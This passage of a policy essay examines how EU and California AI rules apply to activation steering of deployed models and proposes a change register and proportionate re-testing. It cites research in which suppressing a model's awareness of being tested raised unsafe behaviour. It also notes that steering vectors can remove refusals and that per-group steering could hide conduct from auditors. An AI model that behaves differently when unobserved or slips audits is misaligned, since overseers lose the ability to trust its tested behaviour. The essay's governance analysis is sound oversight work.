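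Fine-tuning can also fall far below the threshold. Training all the weights on 1.5 million tokens uses about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, over 3 million times less than the threshold. The Commission's FAQ explains that the threshold was set high to spare most businesses that fine-tune or adapt a model. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, concludes that a company doing modest fine-tuning remains only the provider of an AI system. Since the rule doesn't cover modest fine-tuning, a company that uses steering instead isn't evading it.

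The threshold is still a poor guide to what steering can do. The Commission chose it because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, and because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will affect systemic risk. But the effect of steering depends little on how much compute it uses. Even a vector for an apparently unrelated trait can make a model much easier to jailbreak, and a vector aimed directly at refusal might well change the systemic risk of a highly capable open-weight model.

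Such a vector could meet the underlying test without meeting the indicator. The guidelines aren't binding and require case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could in principle treat whoever applied the vector as a provider. Published research shows how easily a vector can suppress refusal, so the original developer can also foresee this change and should include it in its risk assessment before releasing the weights.

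Under the guidelines, everything a developer does to its own model after pre-training starts is part of one lifecycle, so steering the model doesn't create a new model. The developer must keep the model's documentation current throughout that lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at intervals and before key decisions. That duty would cover a risky steering vector however much compute it took to produce, but the guidelines don't specify whether switching on a vector is a key decision.

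It's also unclear who counts as modifying the model when a host offers steering to its customers. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. By that reasoning, the host is at least partly responsible even if a customer adjusts the steering.

### Duties that apply whatever the method

If the support company did run a high-risk system, several duties would apply even without a substantial modification to the system. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their providers need written procedures for managing modifications and for testing before, during and after development. A business that uses a vendor's system must follow the vendor's instructions and monitor the system's performance. Adding a vector that the instructions don't allow would therefore probably breach the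 business's duties, even if the vector worked well.

The rules on records would help with the customer who complained in June about an answer from March. According to Osborne Clarke's text, businesses must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, and providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after release. The March logs would still be available in June, but might be gone by October. It would be sensible to keep each vector with the ten-year documentation and use the logs to show which one was in use, though the articles on keeping logs don't require each entry to identify a vector.

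The remaining duties for the actual support assistant are more general. The Act's transparency rules, which have mostly applied since August 2026, require companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but not to explain how they adjust it. The Act also leaves consumer protection law in place, so a customer who missed a refund because of a vague answer can complain about the answer without proving that a steering vector caused it.

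California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, comes closer to regulating changes after release. It requires the developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* lists SB 53 among the laws for which a record of changed behavior would be relevant. This requirement to publish a report wouldn't apply to the support company. The law also sets no numerical test for "substantially", so a developer would have to decide for itself whether adding a steering vector counts as a substantial modification.

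### Where companies are known to have used steering

The best-documented uses of steering are in research, safety testing and demonstrations. For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that a developer can serve a steered model to many people at once, but Anthropic openly presented the model as a demonstration.

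Developers also steer models before release to see how they behave in conditions that ordinary tests don't produce. According to Mishra and colleagues, Anthropic reported almost no unsafe responses from Claude 4.5 in standard safety tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, unsafe behavior increased, and the misalignment rate reached 8% with one vector. Steering made the safety tests more informative, but its use in testing doesn't imply that customers received a steered model.

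Commercial systems change a model's output probabilities at runtime for other reasons. Camargo cites text watermarking as a precedent for doing this at scale. Watermarking makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain tokens so that a detector can later recognize its writing. Camargo also describes an assistant that applies stronger steering for users it classifies as more persuadable, but warns readers not to assume that such a system exists.

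There is no good evidence that large providers rely on activation steering, but hidden steering would be hard to detect from outside, so the lack of reports proves little. Large providers also have ordinary reasons to avoid it, since a good prompt usually does less damage and steering complicates the caching that busy services depend on. Companies that run open-weight models are more likely to experiment with steering, and they publish much less about what they do.

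### The case that there is a gap

Safety test results apply to the configuration tested. If the support company tests its assistant on Monday and turns on a steering vector on Tuesday, Monday's results may no longer apply to the assistant customers are using. Camargo describes this as the difference between auditing a model and auditing the deployed system. A new prompt can cause the same problem, but prompt-based tests can't reproduce the internal states that steering creates, so even a very large set of earlier tests may miss the new behavior.

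Steering also removes several points at which someone would normally question a change. Fine-tuning needs training data, a training run and new weights, each of which leaves records and often involves another team. Once a steering vector exists, an engineer can change the assistant's behavior by editing one number. The weights and the model's name stay the same, and users have no hidden prompt to extract.

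A company could use a different steering strength for each group of customers. An auditor who opened a test account would see only the setting for that account, and could approve an assistant that treats other customers differently.

The legal triggers don't apply to the support company, so no rule specific to AI changes clearly requires it to test the vector, keep it or tell anyone about it.

### How far the replies succeed

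The most common reply is that deployed systems already change all the time. Companies edit prompts, adjust filters, send requests to different models and replace the documents an assistant looks up. OpenAI softened GPT-4o's flattery by changing a hidden prompt late on a Sunday night, and few people would have wanted that change to wait for a formal assessment. Schnurr also reports that providers routinely send randomly chosen users to an updated version to compare it with the old one. The AI Act's exemption for research before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the law on such tests is unsettled for systems that aren't high-risk.

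This reply shows that steering isn't a special loophole, but not that oversight works, since the support company's prompts go unreviewed just as its vectors do. The gap is in how the rules treat all runtime configuration, and a rule about steering alone would push companies towards other methods with the same effect.

Another reply is that system-level duties and liability already give companies a reason to be careful. These work fairly well for the customer with the missed refund, who suffered a definite loss and has the answer in writing. They work badly when the harm to each person is small. If a vector made an assistant recommend one brand slightly more often to a million people, hardly any of them would notice, and even fewer would sue.

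Steering is easy to reverse, which is a reason not to require approval before every change, since a slow procedure would delay the removal of a faulty vector. But an operator reverses a change only after noticing a problem, and a problem could go unnoticed for months. Testing that finds it earlier is more valuable than being able to fix it within a minute of noticing it.

Fairly little about overseeing runtime changes is specific to steering. A steering vector can't be read the way a prompt can, and its strength can vary continuously, so there are far more settings than anyone can test. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, and may require no training. A LoRA that the operator switches on and off at runtime shares most of these features, but it has to be trained. Only someone with access to the running model can steer it, which limits the problem.

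The boundary between weights and runtime is partly artificial, because an operator can store a fixed steering vector in the weights instead of adding it at runtime. A rule that required new tests in only one of these cases would treat the same change in behavior differently depending on where the vector is stored. Rules based on how much the behavior changes, like the AI Act's definition of substantial modification, avoid this problem, but they need better measures than the Act provides.

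### A register and tests in proportion to the change

The easiest remedy is a change register that covers prompts, vectors, LoRAs, filters and sampling settings. An entry for a vector would include the file, all its settings, the dates, the reason for the change, who approved it and the test results. The sample report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* is a useful model for harder cases. It records the measured change in behavior, the evidence about its cause, and what is still unknown, such as when during training the change first appeared. A support company wouldn't need that much detail for each adjustment, but it should at least record what it didn't test.

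Re-testing costs more. If the company changed its vector every week and generated 384 steered answers each time, it would need about 20,000 answers a year. At the rate of Ong and colleagues' experiments, generating and judging them would take roughly 30 GPU-hours, which is affordable. Having a person review 200 answers a week in each language, at two minutes per answer, would take almost 350 hours a year per language. Few companies would do that for every small adjustment, so the amount of testing has to depend on the change:

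| Change | Before it goes live | Who should hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a configuration that passed its tests | Nothing | Entry in the register |
| New strength within a tested range | A short automatic test | Entry in the register |
| New vector, layer, token position or gate, or a strength outside the range | Full tests of side effects, refusals and jailbreaks, with human review in each language | Auditors, and businesses that build on the assistant |
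| Steering that differs between groups of users | The same tests for each group, approved by someone outside the team | Auditors, businesses that build on the assistant, and the users |

Letting operators return immediately to a tested configuration preserves the main benefit of reversibility. The tests have to be recent enough to apply to the current model and the languages customers now use.

A re-testing threshold based on α would not work, because the same α has very different effects in different layers and models. A regulator or company could instead measure how much the vector changes the output probabilities on a fixed set of prompts, as Luo and colleagues did to make different vectors comparable. A safety test would still be necessary, because a vector could stay below the threshold on ordinary prompts and still make the assistant easier to jailbreak.

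Limits on who may steer a model work best when users access it through a host. The host could offer customers a few named controls with capped strengths instead of letting them insert any vector. If it offered ten on-off controls and allowed only one at a time, it could test ten settings instead of 1,023 combinations. Within a company, requiring a second person to approve each new vector would restore some of the scrutiny that a training run gets. Such limits do little for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can steer it in private.

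Operators of connected systems also have to be told about changes. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update to the scoring system can make the alarm less reliable even if the alarm system is unchanged, and a planned update might not count as a substantial modification. If the support company has a program that approves refunds based on the assistant's answers, a vector that makes the assistant express more doubt could cause the program to reject valid claims. The program's operator needs to know when the change was made and what it was meant to do.

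Companies may object to giving auditors their vectors and settings because these are trade secrets. Auditors could be required to keep them confidential, as the AI Act already requires of authorities that obtain technical documentation and logs from providers of high-risk systems. Customers have little use for the vector itself, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The customer in March would have benefited far more from a dated notice that the assistant now expresses more doubt about deadlines, with a link to the official refund policy.
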